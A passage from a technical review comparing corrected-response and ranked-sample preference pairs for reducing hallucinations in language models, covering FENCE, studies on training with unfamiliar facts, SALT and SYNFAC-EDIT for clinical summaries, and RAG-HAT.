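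Even those 5.5 points need some caution, because it isn't clear how many people appeared in both the training and test sets. The experiment used 10,000 pairs. At 20 rejected samples per person, that implies 500 people, more than the 183 in the test. But Xie and colleagues state that Kang and colleagues used the same prompts for training and testing. If so, a model trained on retrieved biographies could have memorized facts about the people in the test.

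When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with separate training and test people, corrections helped much less. The gain for Llama2-7B-chat was 4.1 points, whereas Kang and colleagues had reported gains of 10.5 to 17.1. FactTune's gain barely changed (8.0 points, against 8.6 in the original comparison). One possible reason for the smaller gain from corrections is that training and test people overlapped in the original comparison. Another is that the repeat used five rejected samples per person instead of 20.

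### How FENCE builds its pairs

FENCE is a version of Llama3-8B-chat that Xie and colleagues trained to check claims against documents. They used public datasets of human judgments and added written critiques explaining the verdicts. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten fact-checking datasets, training raised the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) from 66.4% to 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Its error rate is still about one in four, so some "corrections" will change claims that were true.

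The model to be improved is called the generator. For each person, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The generator samples five biographies, which FENCE will revise one passage at a time.
2. Llama3-70B-chat splits a passage into claims. Search tools collect documents on each claim, and FENCE labels the claim supported, contradictory or unverified and writes a critique.
3. For every claim that is not supported, the generator answers the question "Is this claim factual?" with "true", "false" or "unknown". It sees no documents at this point.
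4. If the answer is "unknown", the generator deletes the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim with the help of the critique.
5. The generator continues from the revised passage, and the next passage goes through the same steps. The procedure revises at most three claims in each of the first three passages.
6. FENCE scores all ten biographies, five original and five revised, by the share of their claims that it finds supported.
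7. The generator first trains on the $k$ highest-scoring biographies by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which simply makes the given texts more probable. It then trains with DPO, where the chosen response is one of those $k$ and the rejected response is any biography with a lower score.

Step 6 guards against failed revisions, since a biography that got worse can't outrank its original. Step 7 mixes several kinds of pair. A revised biography may face its own original, the original of another revision, or another revised biography, and a good original may be the chosen response. With ten biographies there are at most

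$$\binom{10}{2}-\binom{10-k}{2}$$

pairs per person, which is 24 for $k=3$.

### Corrected biographies against ranked samples

To find out which parts of the training method matter, Xie and colleagues trained several versions of Llama3-8B-chat on biographies of 400 people and tested them on 100 others, using FENCE as the checker each time. The pair counts below are calculated from their descriptions and don't account for ties.

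| Training data | Pairs per person | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 17.83 | 17.16 | 50.96 |
| SFT on the best sample | – | 21.19 | 16.47 | 56.26 |
| Corrected biographies | 5 | 20.68 | 14.42 | 58.91 |
| Ranked samples | 10 | 20.07 | 12.89 | 60.89 |
| Both | 35 | 20.03 | 11.09 | 64.37 |
| Both, deleting unfamiliar facts | 24 | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.41 |

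Corrections alone improve on the base model by eight points, and ranking alone by ten. Combining the two is 3.5 points better than ranking alone, so revised biographies seem to add something the original samples lack.

Part of the gap between corrections and ranking comes from how much the models write. The model trained on corrections makes about two more claims per biography than the model trained on ranked samples. It states 0.6 more true facts but makes 1.5 more errors, so its FActScore is lower. A user who wanted the most true facts might prefer it, but most people would probably give up the extra facts to avoid the extra errors.

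The other comparisons, in which each untrained model served as its own checker in place of FENCE, had results in the same direction. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative.

| Model and test | Base model | Corrected biographies or answers | Ranked samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-chat, FActScore | 38.57 | 42.66 | 46.60 |
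| Llama2-7B-chat, TruthfulQA | 38.83 | 51.07 | 52.48 |
| Llama3-8B-chat, FActScore | 50.96 | 57.18 | 58.45 |
| Llama3-8B-chat, TruthfulQA | 58.89 | 63.01 | 64.58 |

Ranking beats correction in all four comparisons, and also when FENCE is the checker. Replacing the untrained Llama3 checker with FENCE improved corrections by 1.7 points and ranking by 2.4, so the gap widened. A poor checker therefore doesn't explain why corrections do worse, even though a bad correction adds a new falsehood to the chosen text while a bad ranking only swaps two samples.

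### How much the comparison can bear

The versions differ in the number and variety of their training pairs, as well as in the source of the chosen text. The corrections-only version makes five pairs per person, each with the same revised biography as the chosen response and one of the model's five samples as the rejected response. Ranking produces ten pairs per person, with up to four different biographies as the chosen response. Over 400 people, this gives 2,000 pairs for the corrections-only version and 4,000 for ranking. The corrections-only version also skips the scoring step, so its chosen biography may be less accurate than some of the rejected samples.

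The number of pairs also affects the combined version. Without deletion, it scored 61.96 with $k=1$, 64.08 with $k=3$ and 64.37 with $k=5$. With $k=1$, it has nine pairs per person, about as many as ranking alone, and its advantage over ranking is only 1.1 points. Much of the 3.5-point advantage may therefore come from having more pairs, or more biographies for the first round of fine-tuning, rather than from the quality of the revisions. Xie and colleagues did not run an equal-sized test, which would sample ten biographies per person and rank them all without corrections. This would take less work than revising five.

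The test is also small, with only 100 people. If the scores of individual biographies have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and two models' scores for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two models' averages has a standard error of 2 points. That is as large as the gap between corrections and ranking, but much smaller than the full recipe's improvement of more than 14 points. The two-point gap is more believable because the same ordering appears on Llama 2 and on TruthfulQA, although these comparisons aren't independent, since they share people, prompts and methods.

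Some of the improvement may come from refusals. After training, the generator declined more often to write about rarely mentioned people, and FActScore leaves out prompts that a model declines. But Xie and colleagues found gains at every level of fame, and refusals can't explain the gains for well-known people, whom the model almost never declines to describe.

A more basic limitation is that only one of the five rejected biographies can be the text that the checker corrected, and even that one diverges from the chosen biography after the first repair. The result helps show whether a corrected biography makes a good chosen response, but it provides little evidence about pairs that differ only in the false words, where the case for precise error localization is strongest.

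Each additional round of revision made the best chosen biographies more accurate, but accuracy on the test people levelled off after the third round. Kang and colleagues' web-search results show the same pattern. A chosen response can contain facts that the model has no good way to learn from it.

### Why true but unfamiliar facts can do harm

Suppose a model has never learned when Marta Lindqvist published her flora, and an editor changes its guess from 1912 to 1907. The new date is true, but nothing the model has learned supports it any more than the old one. Training the model to write 1907 may teach it the date, but it may also teach it to state precise dates it hasn't learned, which is the behavior that produced 1912.

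Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with short questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer, they asked each one with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. For each set they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 was right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

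The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little damage because the model had not yet learned most of them. But after 50 passes, the accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts had fallen from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On facts that the original model had known best, its accuracy had fallen from 95.6% to 55.8%.

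Gekhman and colleagues summarized the relationship with a linear model:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it. The effect also extended, more weakly, to types of question absent from the training data.

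Facts that the model got right only some of the time made the best training examples. Training on them raised overall accuracy to 43.6%, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it always got right. This is encouraging for corrected pairs, because if a model sometimes writes 1907 and sometimes 1912, the correction reinforces an answer it can already give.

These experiments used one model, short answers and SFT. Gekhman and colleagues expected that the findings might apply to DPO, but left the question to later work. The difference could matter because DPO, unlike SFT, doesn't necessarily make the true date more probable. FENCE runs SFT on its best biographies before DPO, so it does expose the generator to new facts in the way Gekhman and colleagues studied.

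### How one new fact can damage another

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. After Qwen 2.5-1.5B was trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had known before fell about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop.

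They then looked for the cause by teaching the model about invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. With 10,000 invented facts, the model lost 10.3 points on real places when the names were realistic and 2.1 when they were codes. With a million facts, it lost 39 points with the realistic names and never more than 4 with the codes. If the harm came only from a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused similar losses.

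Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of memory, in which a vector $k$ represents each subject and a vector $u$ represents each answer. Learning that a new subject has answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\delta_y=\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, while the same lesson about a random code hardly affects Milan. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

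Corrected biographies are close to the worst case in this account, because people have similar names and careers. The formula can also be adapted to DPO on an edited date. DPO raises the score of 1907 and lowers that of 1912, so $u_a-\bar u$ becomes $u_{1907}-u_{1912}$ and the similarity factor stays the same. Correcting Lindqvist's date could then shift the model's dates for other Swedish botanists from 1912 towards 1907, even for one who did publish in 1912. Nobody has measured this in the biography experiments.

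One remedy penalizes the model whenever its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. DPO also has a reference model, but its training objective contains no separate penalty of this kind, so it may not give the same protection. Another remedy trained only the attention layers, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones.

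### Retrieved biographies as the chosen response

In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues provide evidence on unfamiliar facts in preference training. The pretrained Llama-2 7B wrote much more accurate biographies when they gave it passages from Wikipedia than when it wrote from memory. They then trained the same model on the more accurate biographies, without giving it the passages.

| Llama-2 7B | Correct claims | False claims | FActScore |
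|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from memory, no training | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Writing with retrieved passages, no training | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on the retrieval-backed biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| The same, then DPO with retrieval-backed biographies chosen and its own rejected | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |
| SFT on its own biographies, then DPO on its own ranked samples | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |

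Preferring the more accurate biographies lowered the score from 39.1 to 23.5, mostly in the DPO stage. Ranking the model's own samples raised the score slightly. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to information that the model had not learned in pretraining. They later replaced human-written answers to factual questions with the 70B model's own, which raised its biography score after SFT from 44.7 to 49.5. This result fits their explanation.

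The result doesn't transfer directly to corrected pairs. A correction that changes one date adds one new fact and keeps the style the same, whereas the chosen biographies were entirely new texts that could differ from the rejected ones in style and choice of detail as well as in accuracy. After training, the model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with roughly 35 in either set of untrained outputs. It also became less accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar facts from the effect of whatever caused the extra length.

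Kang and colleagues also obtained the opposite result from a similar design. Training on pairs with retrieval-backed biographies as the chosen responses raised Llama-2-7B-chat's score from 36.8 to 50.2. Their use of the chat model, a different search tool and a different scoring program may have contributed to the difference. An overlap between the people used for training and testing may have contributed too, since the retrieved facts would then help rather than hurt by including answers to the test. Lin and colleagues trained on 500 people and tested on 183 others, so their result deserves more weight as evidence about people not seen in training.

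### Deleting a claim instead of correcting it

FENCE's rule for unfamiliar facts is meant to address this problem. If a 1912 publication date for Lindqvist is unfamiliar to the generator, the revised biography omits the date. The chosen response then contains no unfamiliar facts, so training favours leaving out such details over guessing them.

The measured benefit of deletion is small. In the ablation, the best score is 65.41 with deletion ($k=3$) and 64.37 without ($k=5$). At equal $k$, deletion gains 0.96 points for $k=1$, 1.33 for $k=3$ and 0.75 for $k=5$. Differences of this size could easily be noise on 100 biographies, although the direction is consistent. The model trained with deletion was no less informative overall, producing 20.40 correct claims per biography against 20.03 without deletion. It wrote more about famous people than the base model did, and less about obscure ones.

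The rule may miss the cases that matter most, because the generator judges the false claim and not its replacement. A model that is confident about 1912 will answer "true", so FENCE corrects the date to 1907 even if the model has never seen that year linked to Lindqvist. The answer "unknown" identifies claims the model is unsure about, which are not the same as claims whose corrections it can't learn.

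A closer test would repeatedly ask the generator when Lindqvist published her flora and count how often it answers 1907, as Gekhman and colleagues did with their questions. There are 400 people with five biographies each and at most nine revised claims per biography, which makes at most 18,000 claims to check. Sampling 170 answers per claim would produce about 3 million short answers, a fifth of what Gekhman and colleagues generated. They caution that long texts would also require a reliable way to compare sampled answers with the true one.

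Gekhman and colleagues tried a more explicit alternative to deletion, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With half the training facts unknown, ordinary training gave 43.0% accuracy at the early stopping point and 38.8% after long training. With the replacement, accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% at both points. It answered only 58.7% of the questions at first and 55.6% later, so the higher figure partly reflects easier questions, but accuracy no longer fell with long training. Deletion is more practical for long text, because a biography can't have "I don't know" in every other sentence.

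### Later designs

More recent work on long answers has mostly built on ranking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) samples ten responses per prompt and keeps the pair with the largest difference in factual precision. The difference must exceed 0.1, and the responses' lengths may differ by at most 10%. This yields 3,700 pairs, and the length limit avoids one accidental difference between samples without editing any text. Neither this work nor Kaplan and colleagues' study repeats the comparison between corrections and ranking, so the direct evidence on biographies still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3, small models released in 2023 and 2024.

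*EAVer* (2026) uses strict corrections again, in a narrower setting. It trains a model that checks facts by searching for evidence and then labelling each claim as supported or unsupported. The rejected response is the model's own output, and the chosen response is the same text, including the searches and notes, with only the wrong labels reversed.

The design avoids several difficulties that biographies pose. The correction swaps one of two familiar labels for the other, so it adds no unfamiliar fact. Each label appears in both the checking step and the final answer, and *EAVer* changes the two together so that they don't contradict each other. The 794 pairs are also almost evenly split, with 405 changing "supported" to "unsupported" and 389 doing the reverse. If all of them changed "supported" to "unsupported", the model could learn to call every doubtful claim unsupported.

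## Edited clinical summaries: SALT and SYNFAC-EDIT

A corrected biography may state a fact that the model never learned. Summaries largely avoid this problem because the source text is in the prompt. If a patient says their chest pain is back and the model's note leaves this out, a correction teaches the model to read the conversation more carefully, without having to teach it new facts about the world.

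Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, trained models on corrections that physicians made during their work. Abridge AI, a company that turns recorded doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes, gave its users a dashboard for checking and fixing the drafts. The company's summarizer, built on Google's T5-small model, wrote each note in short pieces, one for each group of related remarks. In one case, the patient answered a question about chest pain with "I did, yeah, I do", and the user changed the draft from "chest pain" to "Confirms chest pain." In another, the draft listed "Fish oil" and the user added the dose the doctor had said aloud, two capsules twice a day.

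The dataset covers 215 conversations from ten physicians. Yao and colleagues used 70 of the notes for training, which gave 1,279 examples, each with a piece of conversation, a draft summary and its edited version. The edits changed 6.17% of tokens on average.

The physicians' edits include changes other than corrections of factual errors. Both edits above add missing information, and neither replaces a false statement. Users could change anything, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate error corrections from personal preferences. In some cases the correct fact may also be missing from the prompt, since the model is given an automatic transcript and a physician who was in the room may know what was transcribed incorrectly.

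### How SALT uses an edit

Yao and colleagues' training method, Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT), works on single tokens where DPO works on whole responses. It first lines up the draft and the edited summary with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed for comparing protein sequences. The algorithm keeps both texts in order and inserts gaps where one has no counterpart in the other. SALT then labels every token as kept, removed or added, with a replaced token counting as one removal and one addition. The paper's own example, shown here word by word, looks like this:

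| Draft | patient | takes | one | – | – | aspirin | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited** | patient | doesn't | want | to | take | aspirin | – |
| **Label** | kept | replaced | replaced | added | added | kept | removed |

Training raises the probability of kept and added tokens and lowers that of removed ones. In simplified notation, the loss for one example is

$$\ell_{\text{SALT}}=-w_K\sum_{t\in K}\log p_t\;-\;w_A\sum_{t\in A}\log p_t\;-\;w_R\sum_{t\in R}\log(1-p_t)$$

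where $K$, $A$ and $R$ are the kept, added and removed tokens, the $w$'s are positive weights, and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given the conversation and the words before it in its own text. Kept tokens count twice, once in the draft and once in the edited summary. The last sum is called unlikelihood training. (The paper's printed equation applies the unlikelihood term to added tokens too. This contradicts its description of the method and is presumably a slip.)

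This loss differs from DPO in two ways. The penalty on a removed token fades as the token becomes rare, because the push on its score is proportional to $p_t$, so making an already unlikely error even less likely gains little. The loss also has its own anchor, because it falls as the absolute probability of the added tokens rises. In the Lindqvist example, DPO's loss was lower for outcome B, where the true date became rarer than before training. With all weights equal to 1, SALT's loss on the edited date is 4.42 before training, 2.41 for outcome A and 4.61 for outcome B. Under SALT, outcome A is therefore better than outcome B, and outcome B is worse than no training.

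SALT has its own weakness with unchanged words that follow an edit. In the aspirin example, "aspirin" is a kept token in the draft, so training makes it more likely after "patient takes one", the start of a false statement. If an editor changes Lindqvist's date but leaves "two years before the First World War" unchanged, SALT makes that phrase more likely after both the original date and the corrected one.

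### SALT and DPO on the physicians' edits

The cleanest test trained the T5-small summarizer that had written the drafts. Yao and colleagues compared SALT with ordinary likelihood training on the edited summaries alone, which shows how much the rejected drafts contribute. They measured word overlap with the physicians' versions (ROUGE-1) and overlap in medical terms (UMLS-F1, based on a standard medical vocabulary). Adding the drafts raised ROUGE-1 from 57.8 to 58.4 and UMLS-F1 from 61.0 to 62.1, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both measures.

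Compared with likelihood training, SALT produced 5% fewer of the words that physicians had removed, but also 7% fewer of the words they had added. It produced 1% fewer of the removed medical concepts and 7% more of the added ones. Training only to penalize the drafts, without examples of the corrected text, reduced the removed words by 17% and the added words by 18%.

Yao and colleagues then compared SALT with DPO, using the draft as the rejected response and the edited summary as the chosen one. They switched to GPT-2 with 117 million parameters for this comparison because the DPO software at the time didn't support T5.

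| Training of GPT-2 | Test pairs ordered correctly | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on edited summaries only | 36.8% | 38.1 | 20.3 | 29.2 |
| SALT | 59.1% | 39.4 | 21.5 | 32.0 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 48.4% | 37.9 | 21.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.5$ | 53.2% | 37.2 | 19.1 | 29.1 |

ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and Meteor also measures overlap. The first column gives the share of test pairs in which training increased the model's preference for the edited summary over the draft. SALT did better than DPO on this measure, even though DPO optimizes this ordering directly.

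Yao and colleagues attribute this result to DPO penalizing the entire rejected summary, even though most of its words also appear in the chosen one. This is only partly right, because shared words affect the DPO loss only if they come after the first edit. Another possible reason is that some drafts may have needed no edit. DPO learns nothing from an unedited draft, because the chosen and rejected summaries are identical and the margin between them is always zero. SALT still trains on that draft as text that a physician has approved.

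The result does not show that SALT makes summaries more truthful than DPO does. All the measures in the table compare texts with the physicians' wording, which SALT trains the model to reproduce. The comparison also tests only two values of $\beta$ and no version of DPO with an anchor or with RLHF-V's extra weight on edited tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest restricting DPO's penalty to the removed tokens.

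More importantly for corrected pairs, GPT-2 was trained on edits of drafts from T5-small, so the mistakes were real but not its own. This may matter, because when T5-large was also trained on edits of T5-small's drafts, including the rejected drafts lowered ROUGE-1 from 64.3 to 63.5 and left UMLS-F1 unchanged at about 64.9. T5-small, trained on edits of its own drafts, had improved on both.

### When an existing summary stands in for an edit

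Physicians' edits are scarce and private, so Yao and colleagues also tried "imitation edits". They took a conversation that already had a human-written summary, had the model write its own, and treated the human version as if it were an edit of the model's. SALT could then run on any summarization dataset without new annotation.

When a person writes a summary independently instead of correcting the model's, differences between the two don't reliably indicate errors. The person may choose other words, mention other facts or put them in a different order, and SALT then penalizes accurate wording in the model's summary. Aligning these summaries with the model's marked 45.59% of tokens as changed, over seven times the share for physicians' edits.

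To make training stable, Yao and colleagues ignored isolated changes and penalized only runs of two or more unmatched tokens. They also discarded pairs in which more than 60% of the tokens were unmatched. Together these steps reduced the share of changed tokens to 19.07% and removed 21.38% of the data. Ignoring isolated tokens is meant to exclude changes to punctuation and plurals, but it would also leave some factual errors unpenalized, because a wrong dose, a wrong year or "denies" in place of "confirms" can be a single token.

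Imitation edits still helped a little. On unseen clinical conversations, SALT raised ROUGE-1 from 36.0 to 36.6, compared with 36.1 for likelihood training, while the overlap in medical terms stayed at 58.1. Imitation edits were most clearly useful for preventing forgetting. SALT training on physicians' edits lowered ROUGE-1 on the older conversations from 36.1 to 34.8, but when imitation edits of older data were mixed into the training, the score was 36.3.

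### Adding errors and repairing drafts

In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) replaced the physicians with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared two directions of editing. In both, the task is to write a patient's discharge instructions from hospital notes in MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified patient records.

In the "High to Low" direction, the editor makes the hospital's own summary worse, which gives an injected-error pair. In the "Low to High" direction, the editor improves a small language model's draft, so the draft and its repair have the same form as a corrected pair.

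The editing prompts define errors unusually, by whether content is needed for accurate diagnosis and treatment. The editor may add or omit phrases. An edit counts as harmful if it omits something needed or adds something that isn't, and as a repair if it does the reverse. Mishra and colleagues point out that the editor can replace a false phrase with a true one by omitting the first and adding the second, but the prompts mostly direct the editor towards what a summary should include. They also limit the editor to five extra words.

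One of their examples involves a patient recovering from heart surgery. To repair the draft, GPT-4 added a sentence about the operation and deleted the advice to keep creams and ointments off the incisions. A doctor judged the addition useful, but not the deletion. GPT-3.5 also proposed deleting the instruction not to drive for about a month. Neither model replaced a false statement with a true one.

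A doctor and two medical students reviewed ten samples and found about half of the additions in the Low to High direction helpful (52% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-3.5), but few of the deletions (12% and 7.5%). They preferred to use the repaired version in only 27% of cases for GPT-4 and 33% for GPT-3.5, so the "chosen" response was usually the one they liked less. Damaging a summary was easier, and the reviewers preferred the damaged copy in under 7% of cases for either editor.

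### Results in both directions

Mishra and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 5,000 notes and tested them on 128. GPT-4 scored the factual consistency of each summary from 1 to 10. Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each trained model with summaries from the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, and picked the more accurate summary in each pair. Each cell below gives the DPO result first and the SALT result second.

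| Model and pairs | Editor | ROUGE-L | UMLS-F1 | GPT-4's score | Wins over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuning only | – | 34.51 | 31.83 | 3.96 | – |
| GPT-2, errors added | GPT-3.5 | 34.70 / 34.34 | 32.82 / 32.03 | 4.24 / 4.04 | 62% / 44% |
| GPT-2, errors added | GPT-4 | 37.35 / 38.55 | 34.76 / 36.47 | 4.42 / 4.60 | 78% / 72% |
| GPT-2, drafts repaired | GPT-3.5 | 34.34 / 34.55 | 32.94 / 33.33 | 4.44 / 4.12 | 66% / 53% |
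| GPT-2, drafts repaired | GPT-4 | 34.30 / 36.95 | 33.64 / 34.35 | 4.34 / 4.48 | 72% / 74% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | – | 38.03 | 35.47 | 6.48 | – |
| Llama 2, errors added | GPT-3.5 | 38.15 / 38.32 | 36.30 / 36.85 | 6.61 / 6.54 | 60% / 56% |
| Llama 2, errors added | GPT-4 | 40.47 / 40.50 | 36.82 / 37.51 | 6.71 / 6.82 | 60% / 74% |
| Llama 2, drafts repaired | GPT-3.5 | 36.48 / 34.87 | 34.51 / 32.84 | – | – |
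| Llama 2, drafts repaired | GPT-4 | 34.92 / 34.70 | 32.95 / 32.04 | – | – |

For GPT-2, repairing drafts worked almost as well as adding errors. With GPT-4 as the editor, the students preferred the trained model's summaries in 72% to 78% of cases, whether GPT-4 repaired drafts or added errors and regardless of the training method. With 50 summaries, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, so these results are clearly better than chance but not distinguishable from one another. Several of the GPT-3.5 results are not distinguishable from an even split.

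Adding errors (High to Low) has a clearer lead on ROUGE-L and UMLS-F1, but the experimental design gives it an advantage because both measures compare a summary with the hospital's own version. The chosen responses in High to Low training are those hospital summaries, while in Low to High training they are edited machine drafts.

GPT-2 improved even though the experts mostly rejected the repairs it learned to prefer. The additions may have taught it to include more medical details from the note, which could have improved its summaries despite the many unhelpful deletions. The results don't test this directly.

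*Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, tested only edits that added errors. It used ChatGPT to make the edits and DPO to train the models. Both models improved here too. In GPT-4's evaluation, GPT-2's score rose from 5.09 to 5.49 and Llama 2's from 6.35 to 6.65.

However, some of the planted errors in these datasets are not actually errors. When GPT-3.5 was asked to make one patient's discharge instructions worse, seven of its nine proposed edits inserted "please" or "and", and only two removed warning signs. DPO on such a pair trains the model to avoid "please" as well as to include warning signs.

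### Why the repairs made Llama 2 worse

Llama 2 did worse on the two measures reported for it after training on repaired drafts than after fine-tuning alone. This was true for both editors and both training methods. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the repairs were too simple for the model because a smaller one had written the drafts.

Llama 2 lost up to 3.3 points of ROUGE-L, whereas lessons that were merely too easy should have produced little gain, not a loss. A more likely explanation, at least for SALT, is that the training taught Llama 2 to write like the smaller model, because a repaired draft still consists mostly of the smaller model's words and SALT raises the probability of every word the editor kept. After SALT training, Llama 2 had a ROUGE-L of 34.7 or 34.9, almost the same as fine-tuned GPT-2 (34.5), and its UMLS-F1 also fell to nearly GPT-2's level. Llama 2 scored lower with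 GPT-4's repairs than with GPT-3.5's in every comparison, and GPT-4 had left more of each draft intact.

This account doesn't fully cover DPO, which has no term that directly rewards the words an edit keeps. But both responses in a DPO pair of this kind come from a weaker writer, and the model in training might never have made the mistakes that the editor fixed.

The Llama 2 experiment therefore doesn't strictly test corrected pairs, because Llama 2 didn't write the rejected responses. The GPT-2 experiment is closer to such a test. The small model that wrote the drafts was apparently also GPT-2, though Mishra and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 20,000 notes kept separate from the 5,000 used to train the final models. Training on the repaired drafts helped GPT-2. Testing whether corrected pairs fail for larger models would require repairing summaries that Llama 2 wrote itself. Neither project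 compared edits with ranked samples from the same model.

Even with the source text in the prompt, a training summary can still contain unsupported facts. One hospital summary in the High to Low data mentions a letter excusing the patient from work for a month, but the clinical note doesn't mention one. A model that learns to prefer such a summary may learn to write instructions that its source doesn't support.

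### Light edits and broad rewriting

GPT-3.5 changed more of the text than GPT-4 did. The ROUGE-1 overlap between an original summary and its damaged copy was 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5. The overlap between a draft and its repair was 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences, and Mishra and colleagues argue that this made SALT's alignment less accurate.

Suppose a draft reads "Denies chest pain. Takes aspirin daily." and the editor swaps the two sentences. The alignment has to keep both texts in order, so it can match only one of the sentences. It labels the other as removed in one place and added in another, and SALT penalizes the removed words even though they were true. DPO doesn't need an alignment, so broad rewriting can't cause this error, although it does add differences that have nothing to do with accuracy.

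With GPT-3.5's edits, DPO beat SALT on both GPT-4's factuality score and the students' choices in all three settings where both were reported. With GPT-4's edits, SALT had the higher factuality score in all three settings, and the students chose it more often in two.

GPT-4 may simply have made better edits, which would help any training method, so DPO can serve as a rough control. When Mishra and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to repair drafts for GPT-2, SALT's ROUGE-L rose by 2.4 points and its factuality score by 0.36. DPO's ROUGE-L barely changed and its factuality score fell by 0.10. Better edits alone would presumably have helped DPO too, so the alignment probably accounts for part of SALT's gain. The evidence is weaker for Llama 2 with added errors, because switching to GPT-4 raised ROUGE-L by just over two points under both methods. A firmer answer would require one editor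 to make the same factual changes twice, once with the fewest possible words and once by rewriting the surrounding sentences.

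## Rewritten answers over retrieved documents: RAG-HAT

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents related to the question and the model answers with those documents in its prompt. As with the clinical summaries, the model can read the facts it needs instead of recalling them. An error in this setting is any statement that the documents don't support, even if it's true.

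In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this definition to 17,790 answers from six models and found at least one error in 43.1% of them. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, described businesses from data records and summarized news. In one case, the source passage gave 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy as the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound and 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for pictures. The model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as a conflict with the source. They also marked baseless statements, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when its record doesn't mention payment.

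Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) used these annotations to build *RAG-HAT*, a hallucination-aware tuning (HAT) pipeline for NewsBreak, a local information service. A trained detector finds the unsupported sentences in an answer, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the answer, and DPO trains a model to prefer the rewrite.

### From detected errors to preference pairs

The detector reads the documents, the whole answer and one sentence of that answer, and labels the sentence as hallucinated or not. The pipeline also writes a description of each error, which serves the same purpose as FENCE's critiques of biographies. GPT-4 receives the original prompt, the answer and these descriptions, and is told to correct the reported errors with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response in a preference pair, with the original answer as the rejected one.

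Song and colleagues trained the detector to output its label directly. When they trained Llama-3-8B to write the description and the label together, its labels were less accurate, even after further training with DPO. They suspect that the description's many words diluted the training signal for the label.

In slides for their conference talk, Song and colleagues give a practical reason for preferring corrections to rankings. The RAGTruth annotators had struggled to agree on which kinds of hallucination were worse. Ranking two faulty answers often requires that judgment, since one may give the wrong opening time while the other mentions a parking lot that doesn't exist. A successful correction is always better than the original, so nobody has to compare unrelated errors.

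Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the full set of 19,721 preference pairs. GPT or Llama models wrote the original answers for 12,107 of the pairs, or 61%, so at most 7,614 are corrected pairs in the strict sense, where the rejected response was sampled from Qwen itself. The other pairs contain real mistakes that Qwen would not necessarily make.

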